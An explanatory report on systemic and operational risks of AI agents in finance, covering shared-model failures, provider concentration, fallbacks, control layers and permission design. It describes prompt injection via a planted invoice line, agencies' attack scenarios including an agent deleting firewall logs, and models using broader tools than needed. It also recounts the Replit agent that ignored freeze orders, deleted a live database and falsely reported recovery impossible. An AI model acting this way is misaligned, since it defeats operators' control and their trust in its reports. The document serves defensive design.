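*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) extends the idea from hiring to agents that can cause losses. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they describe the work as preliminary. They express the harm done by agent *k* as *L*ₖ = *a*ₖ*J* + *ξ*ₖ, where *J* is a shock from the shared model, *a*ₖ is how strongly that shock affects the agent, and *ξ*ₖ is harm from the agent's own separate faults.

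Increasing the number of agents averages out their separate faults but not the shock they share. In an illustration with invented numbers, the shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds one unit of harm per agent, while separate faults add 0.15 on average. Average harm is therefore 0.18. Financial regulators care more about bad periods, so Nagaraj and Lee calculate average harm in the worst 5%. The shock occurs in three-fifths of those periods, which makes the average 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, more than four times the overall average. Adding thousands more agents does not reduce this figure, whereas without the shock it would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added.

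Epidemiologists' models of disease can also describe how errors spread between agents. The outcome depends on the number of other agents each agent is connected to, multiplied by the chance that a fault passes along each connection. If this product is below one, an outbreak dies out. If it is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into four isolated groups would limit the outbreak to about 20% of all agents if it started in only one group, but an attacker who could start it in all four would still reach about 80%.

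Technical barriers may also fail to stop a compromised agent from persuading another to act by making a request look authorised. Suppose each compromised agent spreads the fault to an average of 0.8 others through technical connections. This is below 1, so the outbreak would die out. If persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, enough for an outbreak to reach about 31% of the agents. This assumes that persuaded agents then spread the fault in both ways. If they can only persuade others, the outbreak dies out.

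Nagaraj and Lee find that agents using different models could still fail together if they copy each other more under stress, such as during a market panic. Nobody has tested whether they do. In an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee describe, language models copied others less than finance professionals did. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. However, models told to maximise profit started copying others when it was profitable.

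Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't reduce the shared, irreversible part of the risk, and that limits on common dependence have to come first. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is wrong if the insurer's payment system holds each transfer until someone has checked it. It is more realistic when the agent sends ten payments a minute and people read the log afterwards.

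### What supervisors and insurers have concluded

Supervisors broadly agree about the danger but have published little that would quantify it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole UK financial system, identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, reached a similar conclusion. In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the committee's EU equivalent, added that the uniformity of models could itself amplify financial risk.

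In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on advanced AI and cyber resilience, which reinforced their existing expectations of how firms manage suppliers and recover from AI-enabled attacks. Shelby points out that the rules behind such expectations can miss an agent that keeps running but makes wrong decisions. UK financial firms must set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they can accept to an important service, but they usually express it as a length of time, which such an agent never exceeds. Many firms' agents could therefore go wrong in the same way without any of those firms recording a breach.

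Insurers have changed what they sell. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments, but that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on those three. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market, but his co-authors include people from several established insurers and brokers. The paper also says that most agent risk falls under existing policies that neither mention it nor price it.

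Insurers that address the risk either exclude certain losses, such as those from a large outage at a model provider, or limit cover to tens of millions of dollars. This is reasonable for an underwriter that could face 60 claims in a month, but it means a policyholder's insurance may not cover a failure that also hits all its competitors. The hypothetical insurer should therefore check whether its own policy would pay if its model provider went down.

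### What might keep the damage small

The main argument against this concern is that the market already has some protection. Trout and colleagues note that each provider runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and that most application developers keep a second provider ready as a backup.

Using several models from one company helps when only one is withdrawn, as when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 but left its other models running. It helps less when the company's systems fail, as OpenAI's did in December 2024. A backup with another provider is better, but the claim that most developers have one may be too optimistic for finished agent products, since fewer than a third of those in the AI Agent Index explicitly let customers choose between providers. Many firms switching to the same backup at once could also overwhelm it. If 30 of the other 40 firms in the example already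 relied on the second provider, the 60 firms switching to it would triple its number of customers.

Differences in how firms configure their agents also matter. Two insurers may give the same model different instructions, documents and permissions, so a flaw that costs one of them money may not affect the other. Differences in permissions are the most reliable protection, because an agent without permission to send money cannot pay the wrong account. Instructions are less dependable. Kim and colleagues cite research on computer code which found that changing a model's prompts and settings did not eliminate the similarity in its output. No configuration helps if the provider's service is down.

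The strongest counter-argument is that no disaster has yet hit a whole sector. This is only partly true for outages, since failures at AWS and OpenAI have already interrupted many businesses at once, though with limited lasting harm. Shared models have also changed behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and agreeable, then reversed the update a week later after complaints. Trout and colleagues describe a flaw that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customer data. They say security researchers, not criminals, found most of the documented weaknesses of this kind.

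Failures that spread from agent to agent have so far appeared mostly in experiments and scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examine hypothetical cases in electricity grids and social welfare, and say that research on the subject is only beginning. Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that odd behaviour among interacting agents had never lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. No documented case since then appears to contradict them.

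This record is reassuring about the past, but it covers a period when few firms let agents move money or approve customers. It also captures outages better than shared mistakes, because 60 insurers that each had the same small daily loss would have no obvious reason to discuss it with each other.

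## Mapping and reducing dependence on a provider

A firm can find out how much of its own business would stop without a particular model, though it usually cannot see how many of its competitors rent the same one. To find this out, it needs a list of its agents and the suppliers behind each one. It can then decide which workflows should have a backup and where to put the controls.

### Listing the agents and what they run on

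Finding the agents can take a while because a provider's console shows only the agents built with that provider's product, and sometimes not all of those. *Portal Walkthrough*, a guide to Microsoft's tools, has administrators export one list from Power Platform and another from Microsoft 365, then look for agents that appear in only one. Neither list would include an agent that a claims manager had bought from another company. That agent might appear in expense records or in the identity service, which controls what people and programs can sign in to. Okta's *Give every AI agent an identity* describes automatic scans of browsers, company devices and cloud accounts for agents that employees connected without approval. Okta is promoting its own product, so a firm should still ask its teams what they use.

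Each agent then needs a record, starting with its owner, purpose and permissions. The owner should be a named person who can explain what the agent is for and respond when it goes wrong. Software does not always require an owner. For example, the registry in HashiCorp's credential store, documented in *Agent registry*, requires a display name for each agent but makes the owner optional.

The minimum record in IF4IT's *Enterprise AI Governance Best Practices* also covers the model, prompts, tools, data sources and supplier dependencies. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) makes a case for adding the harness version, because the same model can behave differently after the software around it changes. In the six cyber security agencies' procurement example, other agents gradually came to rely on the procurement agent's output, which suggests that a record should also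 name the agents that would be affected if the recorded agent stopped.

For the hypothetical insurer's payment agent, the record might look like this.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Pay approved supplier invoices that are due |
| Permissions | Read approved invoices, send payments |
| Model | Provider A's model, dated version |
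| Platform and harness | Provider A's agent platform, with version number |
| Cloud | The cloud company whose servers Provider A rents |
| Identity service | The insurer's usual sign-in supplier |
| Tools | Invoice database, mailbox, payment system |
| Agents that rely on it | The agent that forecasts the insurer's cash balance |
| Longest acceptable stop | One working day |
| Fallback | None yet |

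The people who do the work should set the limit on how long it can stop, because the developers who built the agent may not know what happens when it is late. Suppliers can wait a day to be paid, but a customer whose house has flooded can't wait that long for someone to register the claim. The limit applies to the whole workflow, which may use several agents, and the agent with the least reliable provider can hold up the rest.

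Once the records are complete, the firm goes through the suppliers one at a time and lists the workflows that would stop if that supplier disappeared. It should do this for both a one-day outage and a permanent withdrawal, because a workflow that can continue through an outage may still depend on the supplier returning. The exercise tends to reveal suppliers that nobody thought of as AI suppliers. For example, if all 40 of the insurer's agents sign in through one identity service, a fault there could stop every agent even while all the models worked normally.

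Financial firms in the EU already have to keep part of this record under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). EBA's *Request for Clarification on Article 28(3) of Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* quotes the requirement to keep it up to date for each company and for the group. DORA covers insurers as well as banks, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. But the record it requires is a register of contracts with technology suppliers, so it does not show which workflows would stop without a given supplier.

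### Measuring concentration

Suppose the insurer finds that eight of its 12 critical workflows run on Provider A, three on Provider B and one on Provider C. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, turns this split into a single number. It is the sum of the squared shares:

(8/12)² + (3/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.51

The index is 1 when everything depends on one provider, and it falls as the shares become smaller and more equal. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized providers that would produce the same index. For the insurer, this number is 1.9, so its three providers spread the risk about as well as two equal ones would.

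If Provider B's platform runs on Provider A's model, as HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's, then eleven workflows depend on A's model and one on C's. The index rises to (11/12)² + (1/12)² = 0.85, equivalent to 1.2 providers, although the insurer has signed no new contract. The insurer should therefore calculate the index separately for models, platforms, clouds and identity services. If all 12 workflows use the same identity service, the index for that layer is 1.

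Competition authorities often multiply the index by 10,000. On that scale, ThinkTech's *Vendor Concentration* puts the market for running AI models at about 2,900 to 3,100, which the US Justice Department classes as highly concentrated. A firm will learn more by comparing its own figure from one year to the next than by applying that label to its suppliers, because even an equal split between three suppliers would score 3,333, and few firms could sensibly manage more than three.

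The index also counts every workflow equally, so Provider C looks unimportant even if its one workflow registers emergency claims. It ignores how easily the firm could replace a supplier, though eight workflows with a tested backup may be safer than one without. By contrast, under the DORA text in Advisera's *Article 29*, a financial firm must consider before signing whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable", and whether the firm already has several contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones. The part of the article quoted in ISO Docs' *Article 29, Preliminary Assessment Of ICT Concentration Risk At Entity Level* also requires the firm to assess long chains of subcontractors, which would include Provider B's reliance on A.

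The index also cannot detect when two providers' models make the same mistakes. Comparing their errors directly could reveal this, but the result would need careful interpretation. According to *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), whether models seem to agree too much can depend on what the researcher assumes independent models would do, and on the models and questions compared.

### What makes an agent hard to move

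Replacing an agent's model takes minutes, but its prompts, the instructions that tell the model how to do the job, may not work as well on the new one. Developers have usually refined them by trial and error on the old model. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for 11 models and tried each prompt on the other ten. Accuracy fell by only 1.4% on average, but individual results can vary widely. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned on one model improved another model's puzzle-solving in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened it in 16. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the seven others worse. A firm therefore can't tell from a prompt's current performance how well it will work on another model. Rewriting prompts can also take a lot of work. When developers moved an application called Tursio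 to newer models, some prompts grew from a few lines to a page, according to *Prompt Migration* (2025).

Average scores on public tests can hide such problems, which is another reason for the insurer to test a new model on its past invoices. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times per question. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 percentage points higher on average than GPT-5.4, but it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the items, meaning that its success rate on each fell by at least 20 percentage points. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change, so the share may be lower in routine office work.

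With the next upgrade, to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score on the same test fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but barely changed when the marking tolerated differences in format. A person reading the answers might not have noticed any decline, but a payment system that expects the amount in a particular format might reject the request.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and task set. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 57% with a harness called OpenHands and 30% with one called PI, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49% with OpenHands and 60% with PI. A firm that chose its backup from a ranking compiled with a different harness from its own could therefore pick the weaker model.

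The causes were often mundane. Kimi K3, another of the models, sometimes sent an editing command with its content missing, then sent it again unchanged. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed action, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way. In one task to repair payment software, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed with two other harnesses.

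Other researchers found much smaller effects. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order on 36 AI research tasks under all three harness settings, and each model's best score hardly changed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that one open-source harness, OpenCode, suited three models about equally well. Starting with a harness like that should make it easier to switch later, but the insurer would still have to test the backup model inside its own agent.

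Memory is harder to transfer than instructions. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers usually write the rules for what an agent stores and retrieves into the agent itself, so moving to another framework means rewriting them. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) points out that shared protocols can make one agent's request readable to another, but they do not give a company permission to move a user's memory or prove that the new agent can do what the old one did. The integrations with the mailbox, invoice database and payment system also need new credentials and tests.

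Developers can design agents from the start to be easier to move. *GENESIS* (2026), a system of agents for mobile-network research, keeps its instructions in plain text and its detailed logic in ordinary scripts that any agent can call. Its developers expect a move to require mostly a new wrapper around the same material. However, *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) warns that the new host may have weaker security, so a firm should check an agent's permissions again after moving it.

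### What forced moves have cost

The best measurements come from *When the Model Retires* by Kim (2026), a different Kim from the one who wrote the study of shared errors. Kim searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced retired models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The amount of new code in each change depended heavily on how the application worked.

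| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agent with tools | 5 | 63 |
| Application that searches a document store | 7 | 155 |
| Application with a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

These medians probably understate the work the insurer would face. An automatic search picked out the changes, and many were not real migrations. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the three heavier types needed 224 to 411 lines. Line counts also leave out testing time. Only 8% of the projects that named a new model moved to a different provider. Most of the others switched to a newer model from the same company, which should be easier.

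More worryingly, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves came after the old model had shut down. Many developers described a late change as planned and mentioned no fault, so this figure doesn't measure how many applications broke. In about 8% of genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result or, in one application for identifying dog breeds, by answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

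Many engineers recommend an abstraction layer, which translates a standard request into each provider's format so that the rest of the code doesn't have to name a provider. In Kim's data, 70% of projects that already had a layer moved late, compared with 72% of those without. Kim argues that the layer makes the repair smaller, but the median repair added 20 lines in projects with a layer and eight in those without, perhaps because simple projects rarely have one. Experience didn't help much either, since among 85 projects that went through several retirements, 73% of moves were late both the first time and afterwards. A supplier that tells the insurer it supports several models, or has coped with a retirement before, has therefore not shown that it will be ready for the next one.

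### Choosing a fallback

After US lawmakers proposed a bill in July 2026 to let the government throttle or shut down AI models, Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* urged firms to design their processes to survive the loss of any vendor. Few firms could afford that for every agent. Beam AI, a company that sells AI agents, argues that a single provider can be the right choice for a young product, or where one provider is clearly better at the task. It advises firms that rely on one provider to write down what would break without that provider and review the decision every quarter. That advice is sensible for the insurer's less urgent agents, but the 12 critical workflows each need some kind of fallback.

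| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second live provider | Outage or withdrawal at one provider | Shared clouds and shared mistakes | Two contracts and two sets of credentials and tests |
| Tested standby | The same, after a delay | Short outages, or a standby that no longer works | Regular testing and reserved capacity |
| Open-weight model run in-house | Withdrawal and unannounced changes | Faults in the firm's own servers | Machines and engineers |
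| Manual procedure | Any failure of the AI | Large volumes of work | Staff who still know the job |
| Contract terms | Short notice and loss of data | Outages, breaches and government orders | Negotiation, perhaps a higher price |

A second live provider does some of the real work every day, so the firm finds out quickly if it stops working properly. But each provider must be able to take over the other's share. If A and B each handle five payments a minute and A fails, B would need four hours to process all 1,200 invoices unless the insurer had arranged for B to go faster.

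A standby costs less to run but has to keep up with changes in the main agent. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint chose a replacement for the model behind a question-answering service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has had to make such changes about once a year. Its team began with 11 models that had passed cost, licensing, privacy and other checks. The team dropped two for not reliably producing the required output format, three for showing no clear improvement on the old model in tests, and one for being slow.

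Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and used another model to process files, which Qwen3-32B could not do. Claude 4.5 Haiku had given the most accurate answers but was unavailable in three of the four regions outside the US that Verint had to cover. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and attempts to adapt it brought no clear overall improvement. Verint's service answers questions and does not act on other systems, so an agent that sends payments would need more extensive tests.

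Open-weight models may be good enough as a fallback. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best result for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was within six percentage points of the best overall result on general computer tasks, but 17 points behind on the hard command-line tasks. The insurer might therefore use such a model to register claims during an outage but leave complicated disputes until its main provider's service was restored.

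People can take over when no model is available, but not at the same volume. If a clerk needs four minutes to check and pay an invoice, 1,200 invoices take 80 hours, or a full day's work for ten people. A better procedure would have one person who knows how to do the work pay the most urgent 120 and leave the rest. The consultancy BCG argues that dependence on AI is "cognitive rather than operational", because a firm can let the model shape how it thinks until switching seems too risky. At the least, a clerk who has not paid an invoice by hand for two years will be slower.

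### How much downtime a second provider removes

Suppose Provider A is unavailable 0.5% of the time. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so an agent that must run continuously and depends only on A loses 0.005 × 720 = 3.6 hours. The payment agent runs for only 60 of those hours, so it loses 18 minutes on average, which delays payments worth £270,000.

If Provider B is also down 0.5% of the time, and the two providers fail independently, both are down at once for about a minute a month (0.005 × 0.005 × 720 hours = 0.018 hours).

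The result changes if both providers rent servers from the same cloud company. If the cloud is down 0.1% of the time, both providers are down for at least 0.001 × 720 = 0.72 hours, or 43 minutes. Adding a third or fourth provider on that cloud would not reduce this minimum. Moving B to another cloud would, if the two clouds failed independently. Even with a shared cloud, the second provider removes about four-fifths of the original 3.6 hours of downtime, so it may still be worth having.

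These calculations assume that work moves to the other provider instantly. If the standby takes an hour to start, a single 3.6-hour outage stops work for one hour. If the same 3.6 hours came as 36 six-minute outages, the standby would never start in time, and the insurer would do better to wait and retry. Average downtime also doesn't show how long the worst outage lasts. A provider that is down for 43 hours straight once a year has roughly the same average as one that is down for 3.6 hours every month, but only the first would exceed the payment agent's limit of one working day.

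### Terms to settle before signing

A firm has the most bargaining power before it has built anything on a provider's platform, so it should settle the terms for leaving when it signs. Notice of model retirement varies by provider, according to Kim's summary of the standard policies. OpenAI promises at least six months before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes the earliest date it may retire a generally available Gemini model, and gives at least two weeks for previews. A critical workflow should therefore not depend on a preview model.

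Longer notice seems to help customers move in time. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and Kim estimates that 89% of moves away from those models happened after shutdown. The estimate was 13% for an OpenAI service whose customers had a year's notice. Moving off that service required developers to rewrite their code, which may also have made them plan earlier.

The insurer can work out how much notice it needs. If one team takes two weeks to move and test each workflow, the eight on Provider A would take 112 days, so six months' notice would be enough but 60 days would not. Two teams could finish in 56 days, but 60 days' notice would then leave only four days to fix any problems. The contract with Provider B should also require notice before B changes the model its platform runs on, because the insurer has no contract with A for those three workflows.

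The insurer should ask for its prompts, agent memory, action logs and settings in a format that other software can read, and for enough access after the contract ends to collect them. It should keep its test cases outside the provider's platform from the beginning, so that if it loses its agents it can still check their replacements.

DORA makes some of this a legal requirement for financial firms in the EU. Article 28, as reproduced on the website Springlex, requires an exit strategy for technology services that support critical or important functions, including a plan for the supplier's possible failure. Article 30, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the firm and supplier to put their rights, obligations and service levels in one written document. A UK insurer with no EU business could still use both articles as a checklist. However, no contract would have given Fable 5's users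 more warning, because Anthropic switched the model off under a government order.

### Whether to put every agent under one control layer

With agents on three providers, the insurer has three consoles, three logs and three ways to withdraw permission. A control layer is software that registers agents, grants their permissions, logs their actions and can stop them. A single one covering all three providers would let the security team find and halt any agent without first working out who supplied it. It could also keep the inventory accurate if it gave credentials only to registered agents, because a team that forgot to register an agent would soon notice that the agent didn't work.

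The same layer is a single point of failure. If it goes down, all 40 agents may stop. An attacker who takes it over may gain every agent's permissions, and one mistaken rule could block all the agents at once. The insurer could also become as dependent on the layer's vendor as it was on Provider A.

A provider's own console requires no additional supplier and may show more of what happened inside the agent, such as the steps it planned. But it covers only that provider's agents and can fail when they do, as the AWS console did for some customers in October 2025. A provider that closed the insurer's account would probably also cut off access to the console, when the insurer would need the logs to see which payments had gone through.

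A firm can run its own control layer between its agents and its systems. Okta sells a gateway that does this, and HashiCorp's registry can set a ceiling on an agent's permissions when it acts for a user. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, which targets the resources that agents need. A firm can use such controls without the provider's help, because an agent that has lost access to the payment system can't pay anyone, even if its model is still running. But the layer covers only what passes through it. An agent with a separate key to the payment system could go around it, so the firm has to find and cancel such keys first.

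How much the layer's downtime matters depends on how many providers the firm already uses. Suppose the layer is down 0.1% of the time and agents can't act without it. An agent with one provider would be down for about 4.3 hours a month, up from 3.6. An agent with two independent providers would go from about a minute to about 44 minutes, which undoes much of the benefit of the second provider. The insurer could let agents carry on when the layer fails, but they would be unsupervised, and an attacker would have a reason to make it fail. It would be safer to stop agents that can make payments or delete data, and let those that can only read continue for a limited time.

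The insurer is probably better off with one layer that it controls, because a faulty payment agent would pay out £150,000 in the ten minutes staff spent searching three consoles for it. The insurer should run the layer on a different cloud from Provider A's, keep a copy of the inventory elsewhere, and make sure the finance team can block the agent directly in the payment system. A firm with three agents on one platform, none of which can move money, could reasonably rely on the provider's console.

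## Limiting what each agent may do

A control layer enforces whatever permissions a firm has granted, so it offers little protection if the firm has granted too many. Agents tend to have more permissions than they need, because people complain when a permission is too narrow for the work, but an overly broad one causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

### How authority builds up in one agent

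Ordinary software already often has more access than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excess permissions. These figures are not specific to AI agents, but agents can run on the same kinds of account.

The procurement agent described earlier comes from guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies published on 1 May 2026. Mayer Brown's *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and does not have the force of law. The agent's influence extends beyond its own broad permissions because other agents trust its output.

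The agencies also warn against keys that never expire or that several agents share. If the hypothetical insurer's 40 agents all used one account, a thief who stole its key would have their combined permissions. The log also would not show which agent had made a payment.

The attacker in the procurement scenario uses carefully worded requests to make the agent do things an ordinary user could not. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer rights misuses. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* traces the idea to an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers.

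Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare kept its billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging notes, the compiler overwrote the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the customer did not.

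Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and could not indicate which one it was using. He proposed that the customer give the compiler access to a particular file instead of just giving it the file's name, because customers can't give access they don't have.

An agent that reads email is easier to misuse than the compiler, because it may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in emails or documents, a technique called prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider's text gets the agent to act with the user's authority. For example, a fraudster who cannot log in to the insurer's supplier database might send an invoice with a line asking for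 a supplier's bank details to be updated. If the invoice agent has access to the database, it may make the change.

The same thing can happen between two agents. An agent without a permission can ask one that has it, and Reid and colleagues point out that developers don't generally train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

### Why instructions are not enough

The insurer could tell its agent to ignore such requests and use no more access than it needs, but some models use more than they need even when nobody is attacking them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the 11 models used a broader tool in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, did so in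 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

The researchers also made the narrow tools fail temporarily, with connection errors, for example. GPT-5.2 started with a broader tool in only five tasks, but it switched to a broader tool in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Instructions in the prompt helped less once tools began to fail. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an agent is more likely to use excessive access during a partial outage, when staff are already busy. The limits therefore need to be in software that the model cannot override.

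### Eight controls and how they work

Most of these controls appear in some form in the six agencies' guidance.

| Control | What it prevents | Main cost | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity for each agent | One stolen key giving access to every agent's systems | An account to maintain for each agent | The log shows two agents under one name |
| Least privilege | An error or intruder reaching systems the task never needed | Work stops when a necessary permission is missing | An agent has permissions it never uses |
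| Short-lived credentials | A thief using a stolen key for months | Dependence on the service that issues keys | A key still works after the job ends |
| Permission check at every action | An agent acting on an out-of-date approval | Delays and some mistaken refusals | An agent still acts after losing its permission |
| Separation of duties | One agent completing a fraud or an error alone | More agents and handovers | One agent adds a supplier and then pays it |
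| Spending and rate limits | A small fault becoming a large loss | Delays on busy days | Totals exceed the limit |
| Isolation | Damage spreading from one agent to another, or from tests to live systems | Duplicate systems and test data | A test agent can open live records |
| No power over its own permissions or logs | An agent widening its access or erasing evidence | An administrator has to make every change | Permissions change without an administrator's request |

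A separate identity means an account and key that only one agent can use. Reid and colleagues recommend also distinguishing between running copies of the same agent, so that investigators can tell which copy acted. The six agencies advise firms to keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent not listed. A firm can manage forty accounts by hand, but an agent that creates sub-agents all day needs a system that issues identities automatically.

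Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a script because nobody knows in advance every step the agent will take. An insurer could run the agent on test data for a few weeks, record which permissions it used and remove the rest. The agent might then stop at the end of the financial year because it needed a permission it hadn't used in testing. Sub-agents need even fewer permissions, so one that checks a single invoice would get access only to that invoice.

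Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. If the insurer issued a new key every ten minutes during the two-hour payment run, a thief could use a stolen one for at most ten minutes. At the agent's normal pace, the thief could send £150,000 in that time. But an attacker who had taken over the agent would receive each new key. The insurer would also need 12 keys for every run, so a fault in the service that issued them could stop payments.

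The agencies use a customer-support agent to show why a permission check at launch is not enough. In their scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component and gives it broad access at launch. An attacker takes over the component and uses sensitive account functions while the agent keeps relying on the old permission check. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

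A check at every action can test more than whether the key is valid. Surapani and colleagues argue that it should establish whose authority the agent is using and whether that person authorised this particular action. If each check took a tenth of a second, 1,200 checks would add only two minutes to the insurer's run. Mistaken refusals would probably take more time, since someone has to investigate them.

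Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that many actions cause together. An agent allowed to pay up to £5,000 at a time could make 1,000 payments of £4,999, and each would pass the check. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents. A limit on total spending is fairly easy to set, because a payment system can add up the day's payments. Limits on personal data are harder to set, because several agents could each read something harmless, such as a postcode or a date of birth, that identifies a customer when combined with the rest.

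Isolation and protected logs matter most when the other controls have failed. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to company files. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that any request to delete logs wait for human review. In the insurer's case, the payment system should write its own record of each payment. The ban on changing permissions also has to cover sub-agents, because otherwise an agent could create one with permissions it lacks.

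### The Replit database deletion

SaaStr, which runs a community for people in the software business, lost a live database in July 2025 while using a coding agent from Replit. Jason Lemkin of SaaStr had spent nine days building an application by describing what he wanted in ordinary language. According to TechTarget, he complained on 17 July that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and false reports.

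Lemkin repeatedly told the agent to stop changing the code, including 11 times in capitals. It carried on, and after some database queries returned nothing, it deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. But The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

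Isolation would have mattered most. The application used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. An agent working on a copy could have deleted only the copy. Least privilege would also have helped, because an agent developing an application rarely needs permission to delete every live record. Even a limit of 20 deletions an hour would have saved most of the data.

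The 11 warnings were instructions to the model, and SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. A permission check at every action could have enforced the freeze by refusing all changes until Lemkin lifted it. A separate identity or short-lived credentials would have made little difference, because nobody had stolen a key and the agent was using access Replit had given it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". SaaStr reported that within 72 hours he had announced separate development and live databases, easier restoration and a mode that let the agent plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but thought they still would not enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, live databases run on Neon, a database service, and development databases run on Replit's own infrastructure.

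Most of the detail comes from the customer, but Masad confirmed the main facts, so they are fairly secure. The reason for the deletion is less certain. The agent's explanation is weak evidence because the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

### Splitting the insurer's invoice agent

Suppose the insurer's invoice agent originally had more permissions than its current record lists. It could add suppliers, change their bank details and pay them any amount from an account that held £10 million. A single faulty payment could have sent the whole balance to a bank account the agent had just added.

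The insurer now divides the work among three agents. The first reads incoming invoices and fills in a form with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The second compares the form with the purchase order and approves it if they match. The third pays approved invoices, but only up to £5,000 each and only to accounts already on the supplier list. A member of the finance team adds suppliers and changes bank details. The payment system enforces the limits and restricts the paying agent to its usual ten payments a minute.

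| Arrangement | Most that a faulty paying agent could wrongly send in one run | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with no limits | £10 million | Anyone |
| Three agents, with the £5,000 limit | £6 million | Known suppliers |
| The same, with a daily total of £2 million | £2 million | Known suppliers |
| The same, with the payment system checking every payment against an approved invoice | Nothing beyond the approved invoices | Suppliers with approved invoices |

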